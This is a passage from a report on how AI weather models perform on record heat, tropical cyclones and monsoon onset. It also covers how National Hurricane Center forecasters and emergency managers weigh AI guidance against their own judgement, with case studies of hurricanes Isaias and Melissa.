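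In the heat result, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement two days ahead came from occasions when no record was broken. It gave fewer false alarms, which is useful to a forecaster, but was hardly any better when records were broken. The whole year had only 28 cases of heat far beyond the old record, some of them probably from the same heatwave.

Both teams also found that the ranking can depend on which dataset is used to judge the forecasts. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record-breaking cases in the ERA5 reanalysis and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI models lost most of their advantage when judged against ERA5. They again did better when judged against 5,778 weather stations, although 50–52% of station records still exceeded every AI forecast, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's ensemble. A station can record local extremes that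 are smoothed out in a grid cell, which averages over a wide area.

The original criticism holds up best for wind. Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the comparison between HRES and the three older AI models for 2020. The temperature rankings reversed when they changed the reference dataset, but HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records with either dataset. An agency has good grounds to use AI ensembles for record heat and cold, but weaker grounds to trust them on destructive wind. It has no grounds to treat a single AI forecast as the worst case.

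### Tropical cyclones

The cyclone evidence shows the same pattern, with accurate forecasts of position but winds that are too weak. In Chalumeau and colleagues' 2025 sample of 41 cyclones, WeatherNext 2 gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did in about 90% of cases. WeatherNext 2 and GenCast both forecast peak winds that were too low, while the peak winds in ECMWF's ensemble were within 10% of the reference.

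The researchers chose storms they knew had reached hurricane strength, so the test could not show how often a model forecasts a cyclone that never forms. They warn against treating the results as guidance for operational warnings. They also cite another benchmark, TCBench, in which NOAA's physics-based ensemble forecast storm tracks more accurately than the AI ensembles, so the AI advantage depends on which models and seasons a tester picks.

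McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Weather Bench*, built a fixed set of cases from 2020 to 2024 that anyone can use to test a model. It covers heatwaves, freezes, severe thunderstorms, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain. For heat, cold and thunderstorms it also includes marginal days, to catch models that cry wolf. The team compared HRES with single forecasts from several AI models, and the results varied a good deal by hazard:

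- In the deadly 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, AIFS was the only AI model to beat HRES on the peak temperature at every range. None beat it on the overnight low, which matters because people need cool nights to recover.
- On days with severe thunderstorms, the AI models had better critical success indexes and false alarm ratios than HRES. On the marginal days, they predicted too much severe weather.
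- Among 98 cyclones that made landfall, the AI models' wind errors were larger than those of HRES throughout the Eastern Hemisphere. In the Western Hemisphere they mostly did better on central pressure.

DeepMind and its partners report much stronger results for WeatherNext Cyclones, a model that forecasts everyday weather as well as cyclones. Alet, Andersson and colleagues introduced it in August 2026 in the *Nature* paper *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, after training it on global weather analyses and a database of past cyclones. The abstract, quoted in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*, compares it with leading operational models on storms from 2023 to 2025. It reports an average gain of a day or more of lead time in forecasting track, intensity and the extent of strong winds. This means a three-day forecast from the new model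 is about as accurate as a two-day forecast from the older ones.

If the improvement in intensity forecasts holds up, it would address the main weakness of other AI models. Three days before DeepMind's announcement, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, described AI models' persistent tendency to underestimate storm strength. Training on a cyclone database is a plausible remedy because the database records the storms' actual strength, while a gridded analysis smooths out their peak winds.

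Staff of the National Hurricane Center co-wrote the *Nature* paper. They know what forecasters need, but they also helped to develop the model, so they can't judge it independently. Google DeepMind (2026) is releasing the model openly, which lets others repeat the test. The extra day is an average, and the gain for an individual storm can be larger or smaller.

### The Gulf Coast snowstorm

The best-known counterexample to the claim that AI models can't forecast the unprecedented is a snowstorm. Between 20 and 22 January 2025, heavy snow fell along the US Gulf Coast and broke records at several stations. Moldovan and colleagues found nothing closely resembling it in AIFS's training data. AIFS nevertheless forecast the snow ten days ahead, earlier than ECMWF's physics-based model. By four days ahead, both models had it right. (The paper calls the storm Éowyn, a name that properly belongs to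 the windstorm that hit Ireland later that week.)

This is good evidence that an AI model can forecast a local event far outside the range of its training data. It may have succeeded because the conditions that produced the event, such as Arctic air moving south over a moist coast, were in that data.

The Gulf Coast snow forecast is poor evidence of how often AIFS would succeed. The version tested went into service after the storm, and its developers chose the case. They compared the forecast with ECMWF's own short-range snow forecasts, not with snow on the ground. Nobody has published how many times AIFS forecast Gulf Coast snow ten days ahead and none fell. In the same paper's tests on a full year of rain over Europe, AIFS forecast too few days with more than 10 mm and did worse than the physics-based model on those heavier falls.

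### What German forecasters found

Germany's weather service gave its forecasters six months with AICON, its AI model, before fully adopting it. The service began running AICON around the clock on 2 September 2025, and until the launch the following March, forecasters compared it almost every day with ICON, the service's physics-based model, and with other models. They concentrated on rain, temperature, wind and pressure over Germany and central Europe, up to three days ahead. Göcke and colleagues say the comparisons were meant partly to improve AICON and partly to let forecasters learn how it behaves.

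The forecasters judged AICON about as good as ICON and useful in daily work. It predicted rain along weather fronts better than showers and thunderstorms, and sometimes overestimated the effect of mountains on rain. It tended to underestimate strong winds and smooth out extremes. The service has published no tally of these judgements, so outsiders can't tell how often each fault occurred.

A year of checks against measurements showed more than a three-day view of Europe could. AICON beat ICON on most surface measures in the first few days, but did worse on surface pressure beyond about the second day. About 72 hours into a forecast, it also began to produce unrealistically heavy rain at fixed points along coastlines. In April 2026, a month after the launch, AICON's early tracks for Typhoon Sinlaku were better than ICON's. But once the typhoon strengthened rapidly, part of AICON's track fell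 outside the whole range of the physics-based ensemble. ICON forecast too weak a storm, and AICON's was weaker still.

AICON's forecasts also change less from one run to the next than ICON's. Göcke and colleagues suggest that this consistency makes a model seem more trustworthy and helps with decisions. But a model can repeat the same mistake four runs in a row, and a forecaster who mistakes consistency for accuracy may stop looking for evidence against the forecast.

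### How India chose its models

The Indian programme started from farmers' decision about when to plant. If they plant after a first burst of rain and a dry spell follows, the seedlings can die. In 2025 the agriculture ministry wanted to tell them, weeks ahead, when the lasting monsoon rains would reach their area. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, tested six AI models and ECMWF's physics-based model for this purpose.

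The baseline was the average date of the rains' arrival in past years, which many farmers already know. The researchers started forecasts on fixed dates from May onwards, instead of counting back from a known arrival, so that the test could reveal false alarms. Because the monsoon arrives only once a year, the period from 2019 to 2024 gave them just six arrivals to test. They therefore added 1965 to 1978, years before most of the models' training data begin.

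Most models beat the baseline up to 15 days ahead, typically by about two days of error in the main monsoon region. No model was best on every measure. The team narrowed the field mainly by asking what would make each one unusable:

| Model | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Dropped | Too little skill several weeks ahead |
| FuXi | Dropped | In some summers it forecast no monsoon arrival at all |
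| FuXi-S2S | Dropped | The team could not run it in real time |
| GenCast | Dropped | Too slow to test on enough past years |
| AIFS and NeuralGCM | Chosen | Low errors, few total misses, quick to run |

Ranking the models by average error alone would have hidden FuXi's worst fault, because its average error was competitive. GenCast's scores were among the best, but the team dropped it because it needed roughly a hundred times as much computing as the other AI models. That was sensible, since keeping it would have meant relying on a handful of test years.

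Events to which the ensembles gave a high probability happened less often than forecast, so the programme blended AIFS and NeuralGCM with historical rainfall records to correct the probabilities. It sent the corrected forecasts by text message to about 38 million farmers. That year the rains reached southern India very early and then stalled. Runs of both models started on 20 May had forecast the pause, which lasted almost three weeks.

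### What should keep a model out

Some faults should keep a model out of service. A test doesn't count if it uses years from the model's training data, or if the agency can't run the tested version on live data. Agencies should not base warnings for a hazard on a model that sometimes misses that hazard completely, as FuXi did, even if its average score is good. They should also reject any model if adopting it would mean switching off its backup.

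Other faults justify a narrower limit. AICON forecasts winds that are too weak, which is a reason not to use it for wind warning decisions unless forecasters also have a tested correction or a second model, but this doesn't make its temperature forecasts less useful. It also forecasts false rain on coasts, which is a reason to withhold its rain forecasts there beyond three days. Overconfident probabilities should not be published until someone has recalibrated them on separate data.

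The agency should repeat the tests on each new version, including tests on old storms that the previous version got wrong. It should also save every forecast as issued, because a later rerun might not reproduce the forecast that people acted on. Germany's weather service, for example, decided that making AICON give identical results from identical data would take too much computing.

A model should have to meet a higher standard if an app publishes its output directly. A German forecaster who has spent six months with AICON knows to expect stronger gusts than it shows, but someone reading the same number on a phone has no way of knowing that.

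## Combining AI forecasts with a forecaster's judgement

Once a model has passed its tests, forecasters must decide how closely to follow it in each new storm. At the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), they decide this every six hours, and after each season the centre publishes its own forecast errors alongside the models'. In 2025, an AI model from Google DeepMind forecast storm tracks more accurately than the centre did at most lead times. The centre's records are an unusually direct way to measure how much forecasters' changes still improve the forecasts.

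### Three hours to write a forecast

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, describe a cycle that starts at 1200 UTC (8 a.m. in Miami in summer) and ends three hours later, when the centre releases its forecast. In those three hours, a forecaster has to predict the storm's position and top wind speed at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead.

The forecaster first assesses the storm's current state. Far out at sea, the evidence comes mostly from satellites. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Depression Norbert Discussion Number 22* (2026), a forecaster lowered the estimate of the storm's winds to 30 knots (35 mph) after a satellite radar measured the wind from the roughness of the sea and analysts estimated the storm's strength from its cloud pattern. Nearer land, aircraft fly into the storm and drop instruments through it.

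The forecaster next looks at the guidance, much of which is out of date. NOAA's global physics-based model, the GFS, finishes its 1200 UTC run at about 1600 UTC, an hour after the official forecast has gone out. Software therefore takes the 0600 run and shifts it to match the storm's observed position and strength at 1200. If the old run put the storm 20 miles too far west at that hour, the software moves the track about 20 miles east. It can do this with a run up to 12 hours old.

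Forecasters also look at consensus aids, the simplest of which average the forecasts of several models. The HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA) gives more weight to models that have done well in the past and is designed to reduce their usual errors. Suppose three models forecast landfall at mile 0, mile 40 and mile 100 along a coast. Their average is about mile 47. If their weights, based on past performance, are 20%, 30% and 50%, the weighted forecast is mile 62.

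The forecaster can then depart from the aids, for instance when a model has a known fault that no aid has corrected. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction for its AI model's tendency to forecast hurricanes as much too weak, but only for the single forecast. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, warned that the winds in ECMWF's AI ensemble would still be too low for the rest of the season. A forecaster who knew of the correction but not of this limit could have trusted the ensemble's winds.

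Forecasters also take the previous official forecast into account. If the guidance jumps 60 miles east in one cycle, the forecaster may move the official track only 30 miles. The official track will be 30 miles behind if the jump proves real, but if the next run jumps back, people on the coast will have avoided two large swings in the forecast six hours apart. Lowry says the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness, because officials cannot restart an evacuation decision with every run.

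Finally, the forecaster uses the predicted track and wind speed to work out the hazards. The centre predicts how far winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots will extend in each quarter of the storm, which helps determine where and when watches and warnings are issued. It also writes a few "key messages" on storm surge, wind and rain.

### The 2025 results

Cangialosi and colleagues compare forecasts made in exactly the same cycles. The average track errors for 2025, in nautical miles, were:

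| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Atlantic: HCCA | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: HCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 26.3 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 57.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 81.5 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 |

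DeepMind's errors in the Atlantic were 4% smaller than the official forecasts' at 12 hours and 15–18% smaller from 24 to 72 hours. The report calls this lead slight, which is fair only at 12 hours. The gap looks narrower on the report's charts because they show skill, the percentage improvement over a simple baseline. At 72 hours the baseline's error is 294 nautical miles, so an improvement of 15 nautical miles raises skill only from 72% to 77%.

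In the eastern Pacific, forecasts from DeepMind and the centre were about equally accurate for the first day and a half. DeepMind's errors were then 6% smaller at 48 hours and 27% smaller at 96 hours, even though the official track forecasts set accuracy records at 24 to 120 hours that season.

These are small samples. The Atlantic comparison has 193 forecasts at 12 hours but only 59 at 120 hours, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors. The Atlantic comparison also leaves out the season's first two storms because DeepMind's model was not yet available, and the eastern Pacific comparison leaves out the first five.

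The centre did better on intensity. In the Atlantic, the official forecast had smaller errors than DeepMind's at 12, 24, 96 and 120 hours, DeepMind's had smaller errors from 36 to 60 hours, and the two tied at 72. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast had smaller errors at every range. At 60 hours, its average error was 10.1 knots, compared with 12.8 knots for DeepMind's.

Two other results in the report favour the forecasters, but neither compares them fairly with DeepMind's model. Official forecasts detected more episodes of rapid intensification (a rise of at least 30 knots in a storm's top winds within 24 hours) than the models did. They also had a better critical success index, which takes false alarms into account. However, that comparison pools 2023 to 2025, and DeepMind's model was available for only part of 2025. The official Atlantic track forecasts also changed less from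 one cycle to the next than those of all five models and consensus aids in the comparison, which did not include DeepMind's model.

### "Surpassing any individual model"

The 2025 track results contradict Wallace Hogsett's claim, made in a National Weather Service interview when he was the centre's science officer, that the official forecast is the most skilful and consistent, "surpassing any individual model forecast".

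The claim is easier to defend over several years. From 2023 to 2025, official Atlantic track forecasts had about the same skill as the best consensus aids, and the best individual model in that comparison, ECMWF's physics-based one, was about five percentage points behind. DeepMind's model had too short a record to be included. A reader of the interview could still reasonably conclude that no model had beaten the centre, although by March 2026 the centre's staff had published evidence that one had.

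The gap has since grown at long range. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, compiled results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. Lowry reports that DeepMind's track errors five days ahead were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones. DeepMind's intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the centre's, and HCCA's were the most accurate. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind still led on track in mid-October. These figures are preliminary because the centre revises each storm's recorded path and strength after the season.

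Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped the Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau in September, shows why a model shouldn't be judged by its average error alone. DeepMind's model had much lower track errors for Lowell than the centre or any other model, but Lowry notes that its early forecasts shifted far more from one run to the next than the official ones did. An emergency manager in Kauaʻi who followed every DeepMind run would have had a more accurate track on average, but would have changed plans needlessly several times.

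### Hurricane Isaias

Isaias formed in the southern Gulf on Tuesday 6 October 2026 and reached Florida on Friday night, so forecasters had only about three days to resolve a disagreement between two groups of models. The physics-based models predicted a weaker, slower storm heading towards Louisiana or Mississippi, while the AI models predicted a stronger, faster one heading towards Alabama or the Florida Panhandle.

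The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Depression Nine Advisory Number 1* (2026), issued at 4 p.m. Central time on Tuesday, predicted a hurricane by Thursday but included no watches. At the time, the forecast allowed for landfall anywhere between New Orleans and Panama City Beach, according to Klos's *Tropical Depression 9 Forms in the Gulf* (2026). Twelve hours later there were still no watches, but the center's *Tropical Storm Isaias Advisory Number 3* (2026) said to expect hurricane watches for the northern Gulf coast that day.

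The official track moved east at 10 a.m. on Wednesday but still lay west of both DeepMind's track and HCCA's, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). The forecasters issued watches anyway, explaining that forecasts on the eastern side of the guidance showed a stronger, faster storm. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Isaias Advisory Number 4* (2026) put a hurricane watch on the coast from Bay St. Louis, Mississippi, to Indian Pass, Florida. The watch area included Destin, where the storm came ashore 58 hours later.

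When forecasters do not yet fully trust a model, it is sensible to let it influence a hurricane watch without moving the forecast track far towards it. The track is a single line, and if forecasters move it a long way because of one group of models, they may have to move it back. A watch only requires that hurricane conditions be possible, so a credible minority of the guidance can justify one.

By 4 a.m. on Thursday, the National Hurricane Center forecaster Philippe Papin was giving more weight to DeepMind and HCCA, which had been the centre's best track guidance that year. In *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026), he noted that the physics-based models still lay further west and the AI models further east, and he kept the official track very close to the previous one. Connecting the forecast positions for Friday afternoon and early Saturday gives a landfall near Orange Beach, Alabama,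 between 9 and 10 p.m. on Friday. Isaias made landfall near Destin, about 65 miles further east, at about 8:30 p.m.

The timing was therefore very good, and the position error was ordinary. At that range, two-thirds of the centre's recent Atlantic track errors fall within about 57 nautical miles, almost exactly the distance from Orange Beach to Destin. The storm also made landfall on the AI models' side of the official track. Papin was right to lean towards them, and leaning further would probably have been better.

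HCCA and DeepMind's model may not have been independent evidence. If HCCA was one of the consensus aids that used DeepMind's model as an input in 2026, the two agreed partly because DeepMind's forecast was already part of HCCA's. Forecasters need to know what goes into each aid before they treat two similar tracks as confirmation.

The intensity forecast depended more on aircraft measurements. On Wednesday night, aircraft had measured average winds of 76 knots near the surface, which led the centre to upgrade Isaias to a hurricane. On Thursday morning, radar on another aircraft supported a top surface wind of 70 knots. Papin saw that the storm was strengthening despite strong winds higher up that would normally weaken it, so he chose a forecast near the top of the guidance, close to HCCA's and DeepMind's. His forecast had Isaias peaking at 110 mph, just below major hurricane strength.

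The storm strengthened slightly more. Lowry (2026) reported in *Isaias a Major Hurricane, Poised to Strike the Northern Gulf Coast* that aircraft found winds topping 120 mph early on Friday. The storm then weakened before landfall, as Papin had expected, and came ashore with winds of 105 mph. Meszaros reported that the centre's blended forecast still predicted the storm's strength more accurately than DeepMind's model did.

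After the storm, the company HurriLab scored each model's ensemble with the fair energy score, which is the average distance between the ensemble's members and the real storm, minus half the average distance between the members themselves. The subtraction rewards an ensemble whose spread reflects the real uncertainty, but not one that is confidently wrong. DeepMind's ensembles did best, followed by ECMWF's and NOAA's AI ensembles. The physics-based ensembles were far behind. They predicted landfall at least a day too late, and their track errors were more than double the five-year average. DeepMind predicted the landfall time to within a few hours three days ahead.

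Lowry adds that Hogsett founded HurriLab in June 2026, after leading the introduction of AI models at the centre. That gives Hogsett the expertise to judge the models and a commercial interest in their reputation. A single storm on which the types of model clearly disagree can also easily make one type look better than it is.

### Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa is a better case for the forecasters. It struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of 160 knots (185 mph), tying the record for the strongest Atlantic landfall, and killed 93 people across the Caribbean.

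Melissa's track was hard to forecast because steering winds were weak, the models disagreed widely, and nobody knew how quickly the storm would develop. Even so, four days before landfall the centre predicted a major hurricane over western Jamaica with a position error of only 11 nautical miles, according to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*. The centre's average five-day error for Melissa was about half its 2020–24 average. DeepMind's track forecasts were as good as the centre's or slightly better, and far better than those of any other individual model.

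Forecasters predicted Melissa's intensity especially well. Five days before landfall, when the storm had winds of only 40 knots, they predicted that it would reach Jamaica as a hurricane with winds of 125 knots. They gave almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. Reinhart reports that, in forecasts up to 96 hours ahead, their intensity errors were smaller than those of every model and forecasting aid. Reinhart is a senior specialist at the centre and was presenting its own work, but the forecasts are public and anyone can check them against the landfall.

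The forecasters may have owed part of this success to AI. Hogsett says the AI models settled early on Melissa's likely track and strength and were valuable alongside the physics-based ones. The official forecast still improved on this good AI guidance when the storm was about to become extreme, though it can't show what the forecasters would have predicted without the AI models.

### Do forecasters' changes still make forecasts more accurate?

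Researchers have been asking this since long before AI weather models, and the answer depends heavily on the automated forecast chosen for comparison.

In *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Compared to Operational, Consensus, and Weighted Model Output Statistics* (2005), Baars and Mass compared American forecasters with automated forecasts of temperature and rain for about thirty cities. The automated forecasts came from physics-based models with statistical corrections for each place. An average of several of these forecasts matched or beat the forecasters almost everywhere, and a weighted average did better still. The forecasters did best on the first day and when temperatures were far from normal.

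Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, found larger benefits. Over two decades, forecasters' one-day predictions of at least an inch of rain scored 20–40% better than two American models and 5–15% better than ECMWF's. When forecasters changed a statistical temperature forecast by 8 °F or more, they usually improved it substantially. But forecasters did not beat the best ensemble forecasts that already had corrections for local detail and known biases.

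Both studies suggest that forecasters easily improve on a raw model but struggle to improve on a well-corrected combination of models, except when the weather is unusual. The hurricane results fit this. In 2025 the official Atlantic track forecasts beat the HCCA consensus by 6–7% from 48 to 72 hours, but over three years the two were about level. Part of the 2025 margin may have come from DeepMind's model, because forecasters could see its track that year and the consensus aids did not yet include it.

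Better models also make it harder for a forecaster to improve on them. Suppose 5% of a model's forecasts are seriously wrong, and a forecaster corrects 60% of these but also needlessly changes 10% of the good ones. In 1,000 forecasts, that makes 30 useful changes and 95 harmful ones. If each useful change removes 100 miles of error and each harmful one adds 15, the forecaster removes 1,575 miles of error overall. If an improved model is seriously wrong only 2% of the time, the same forecaster makes 12 useful changes and 98 harmful ones, and adds 270 miles of error overall.

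That example counts every mile equally, which is wrong for warnings. Without one of the 12 useful changes, a storm might have reached a city with no warning. The example still shows that forecasters should intervene less often as models improve, and save their changes for cases where they have specific evidence that the model is wrong.

The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, similarly says its operational meteorologists will use "their expert knowledge where it counts". It says experienced meteorologists at its Expert Weather Hub advise on changes to model output and on how to refine the forecast. Some staff are also taking data science courses, according to the Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*. Deciding where expert knowledge counts is difficult, but the evidence favours using it for the first day of a forecast, unusual weather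 and rapidly strengthening storms rather than for routine adjustments to a five-day track.

### What forecasters add besides accuracy

Forecasters can order extra measurements when a forecast is uncertain, which a model cannot do. In September 2025 hurricanes Humberto and Imelda were close enough to affect each other, and the models' forecasts differed on whether Imelda would approach the south-eastern United States. The centre sent a jet around both storms on the same flight for the first time, to collect more data for the models. Early official forecasts still placed Imelda closer to the coast than it came.

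Forecasters also use evidence that arrives after a model run has started. Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, told the news agency AFP, in a report that eNCA republished, that an algorithm "doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data" to work out a storm's current structure. This overstates the difference a little, because the initial conditions that AI models use include aircraft and satellite measurements. But forecasters can use data that is a few hours newer. On the night Isaias became a hurricane, Papin could use measurements that came too late for an earlier model run.

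Keeping forecasts steady and explaining them also matter, although both are hard to score. In the forecast discussion, Papin explained to other meteorologists why the models' forecasts differed, which models the centre was following and what could go wrong with the intensity forecast. Someone also has to choose the key messages for the public and answer for them, such as the advice in that discussion that residents between Ocean Springs, Mississippi, and the eastern edge of Bay County, Florida, should prepare for long power cuts.

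None of this proves that a forecaster has to edit the track. A centre could publish DeepMind's track unchanged and have its staff concentrate on intensity, hazards and communication. The strongest objection is that the hazards depend on the track. If the track shifts 60 miles every six hours, forecasters have to move the surge and wind warnings too, or the warnings will no longer match the forecast.

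### Trusting a model too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. As a result, people can miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or follow a wrong instruction even though other evidence contradicts it.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students did a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, 59% of responses were correct, compared with 97% among students who had no aid and had to watch the instruments themselves. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although the instruments showed it was wrong. The students had little training, so the rates for professional forecasters may be quite different.

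A hurricane forecaster might not check an aircraft report because DeepMind's track looks settled, or might keep a forecast of slow strengthening after the aircraft has found an eye forming. A model's good record makes both errors more likely, because a forecaster who has checked it fifty times and found no problems has little reason to expect one the next time.

In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977), Leonard Snellman, a senior scientist at the National Weather Service, warned of "meteorological cancer", in which forecasters would stop practising meteorology and simply pass on what the computer produced. If they did this for long enough, they would lose the ability to notice when the computer was wrong.

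The accuracy record since then does not support the most pessimistic version of this view. Forecasters now rely on models far more than they did in 1977, yet over the past couple of decades alone the centre has cut its Atlantic track errors for one to three days ahead by about 75%. However, this record mostly measures forecasters and models together, so it is little evidence of how well forecasters would do alone if the models failed.

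Researchers have tested more directly in medicine whether using AI weakens people's own skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for finding growths in the bowel. When working without the tool, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the time may explain the drop. Nobody has published an equivalent test of hurricane forecasters.

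A centre could easily set up such a test. Forecasters would write a forecast for a past storm from the observations and physics-based models alone, then revise it after seeing the AI guidance. If their first attempts got worse from year to year, they would be losing skill. The exercise would also give them practice for a day when the AI system is down. Recording a first view before seeing the AI track could help on live shifts too, though forecasters seldom have time for it in a three-hour cycle.

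### Trusting a model too little

Forecasters can also trust a good model too little because it is new, hard to explain or memorably wrong about one storm. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it do better than a human forecaster. In a later study, the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Weather forecasters may therefore be more willing to use a model if they can edit its forecasts.

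In 2025 this mistake, if it was one, measurably reduced accuracy. The official Atlantic track error at 72 hours was 81 nautical miles, compared with 87 for the HCCA consensus and 67 for DeepMind. Forecasters improved on the consensus, but would have done better by using DeepMind's track unchanged. They should not be faulted for this, because the model was experimental that season and they could not know in August that it would still be ahead in November. By the end of 2026, the same caution is much harder to justify for tracks.

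Forecasters can also discount the best model if they judge a forecast by how many models agree with it. Suppose five physics-based models put landfall 100 miles west of an AI model's position. A simple average of all six puts it 83 miles west. But if the five share an error in the winds steering the storm, they are closer to one forecast than to five independent ones. In Isaias, the physics-based ensembles were wrong in the same direction. A weighted aid such as HCCA reduces this problem if its weights adjust quickly enough when a new model proves better.

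### What US forecasters think of AI guidance

Wirz, Demuth and colleagues interviewed 29 forecasters between October 2021 and July 2023 for *National Weather Service Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use in Operational Forecasting* (2024). Most were tentatively open to AI guidance. Labelling a product as AI did not put them off and made some more interested, although they generally preferred "machine learning". Several worried that AI would replace them or push them out of the forecasting process. They were also strongly committed to using whatever tools produced the best forecast.

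In *Exploring What AI/ML Guidance Features NWS Forecasters Deem Trustworthy*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) showed forecasters experimental guidance for severe storms. The forecasters wanted evidence of how well it had performed and a chance to explore its output for themselves. The researchers concluded that forecasters build trust in a product over time. This supports long trials like the German forecasters' six months with AICON.

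The interviews are already dated, since most took place before AI models could compete with the best global forecasts. They also dealt with tools for storms lasting hours. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that some meteorologists are now uneasy because an AI model's forecasts are hard to explain.

How forecasters use a model is more informative than what they say about it. A centre can measure their trust by checking how far the official track moves when the AI track moves, and whether forecasters follow the AI track more closely in the situations where it has been most accurate. A forecaster who uses the 2025 results well will follow DeepMind's track but distrust its winds, rather than give both the same weight.

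### Recording and reviewing overrides

An override is a deliberate departure from the automated forecast. Without a record of these, a centre can tell how accurate its forecasts were but not whether its forecasters' changes helped. The NHC has much of what it needs. It compares models over identical cycles, publishes its reasoning in forecast discussions, and keeps each original forecast for scoring even if a special advisory later replaces it. A fuller procedure would work like this:

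1. **Choose the baseline in advance.** The centre names the automated forecast that it would publish if nobody intervened, such as HCCA for intensity. Picking the baseline after the storm would let reviewers choose one that makes the forecasters look good or bad.
2. **Save it before anyone edits it.** The software stores the baseline, the main AI and physics-based forecasts, their version numbers and the time each one arrived.
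3. **Record the change and one main reason.** The software calculates the change. The forecaster selects a reason, such as a new observation, a known model fault, continuity with the last forecast or disagreement among models, and adds a sentence if the change is large. This should take less than a minute.
4. **State what would reverse it.** A forecaster who keeps the track west of the AI guidance might write, "Move east if the next aircraft fix is east of 88°W." The next shift then knows when to reconsider.
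5. **Score both forecasts after the storm.** Reviewers compare the official forecast and the baseline with what happened, and report the results separately for each reason, hazard and range. They should also check whether each change improved the warnings, since a 40-mile error matters more near a city than in the open sea.
6. **Review the times when nobody intervened.** Reviewers pick out the baseline's worst errors and check whether the forecaster had evidence against it. An override log alone would never reveal automation bias, because a forecaster who accepts a bad forecast leaves no entry.
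7. **Change the rules, not just the advice.** If continuity edits keep adding error beyond three days, the centre can limit their size. If forecasters keep making the same useful correction, developers can build it into the consensus aid.

Reviewers will need several seasons of data to tell whether forecasters' overrides improve track forecasts. Suppose overrides reduce track error by 3 nautical miles on average, with a standard deviation of 30 between individual overrides. Distinguishing that benefit from chance would take about (1.96 × 30 / 3)² ≈ 384 independent cases. The 2025 Atlantic comparison had 135 forecasts at 48 hours, and many of them were for the same few storms, so they were not independent.

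The people who run the review should not use it to rank individual forecasters. Forecasters who expect a penalty for a bad override will stop overriding the model. The log will then show excellent agreement with the model, but the forecasters will also follow it when it gets a storm wrong.

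## Deciding when to act: emergency managers and warning thresholds

In most American counties and cities, an emergency manager is the first to decide how to respond to an official forecast. The manager coordinates the police, fire, road and health services and advises the elected official who can order an evacuation. Even with an accurate forecast, the manager needs to know how long each protective step takes and how much harm it would do if the storm missed.

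### How long each step takes

The times below are illustrative, because they depend on the roads, the population and the hour of the day.

| Decision | Time needed before the danger arrives | Cost if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| Call in staff and open the operations centre | 1–3 hours | Overtime pay |
| Clear riverside campsites and close low roads | 1–4 hours | Lost business, annoyed visitors |
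| Open shelters | 6–12 hours | Staff, food and beds |
| Close schools | Overnight | A lost school day, parents off work |
| Evacuate a stretch of coast | 1–2 days | Large costs to households and firms, road accidents |
| Move hospital patients | 1–3 days | Danger to frail patients |

Planners call the time needed to empty an area its clearance time. On a coast, they count back that many hours from the arrival of tropical-storm-force winds, which make driving dangerous. If those winds are due at 8 p.m. on Friday and clearance takes 30 hours, officials must order the evacuation by 2 p.m. on Thursday, about six hours after a hurricane warning would normally come out. A bigger city that needs 40 hours must decide by 4 a.m. on Thursday, when normally only a hurricane watch is in effect.

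### Advice from the local forecast office

Emergency managers receive the same warnings as the public, but they can also ask a forecaster what a warning means for a particular river crossing. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service’s Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) describes how the weather service's 122 local offices send briefings and situation reports to their partners, telephone them, and answer questions on a messaging platform called NWSChat. A 2017 law requires each office to have a warning coordination meteorologist, who gets to know local officials and helps them plan before a storm.

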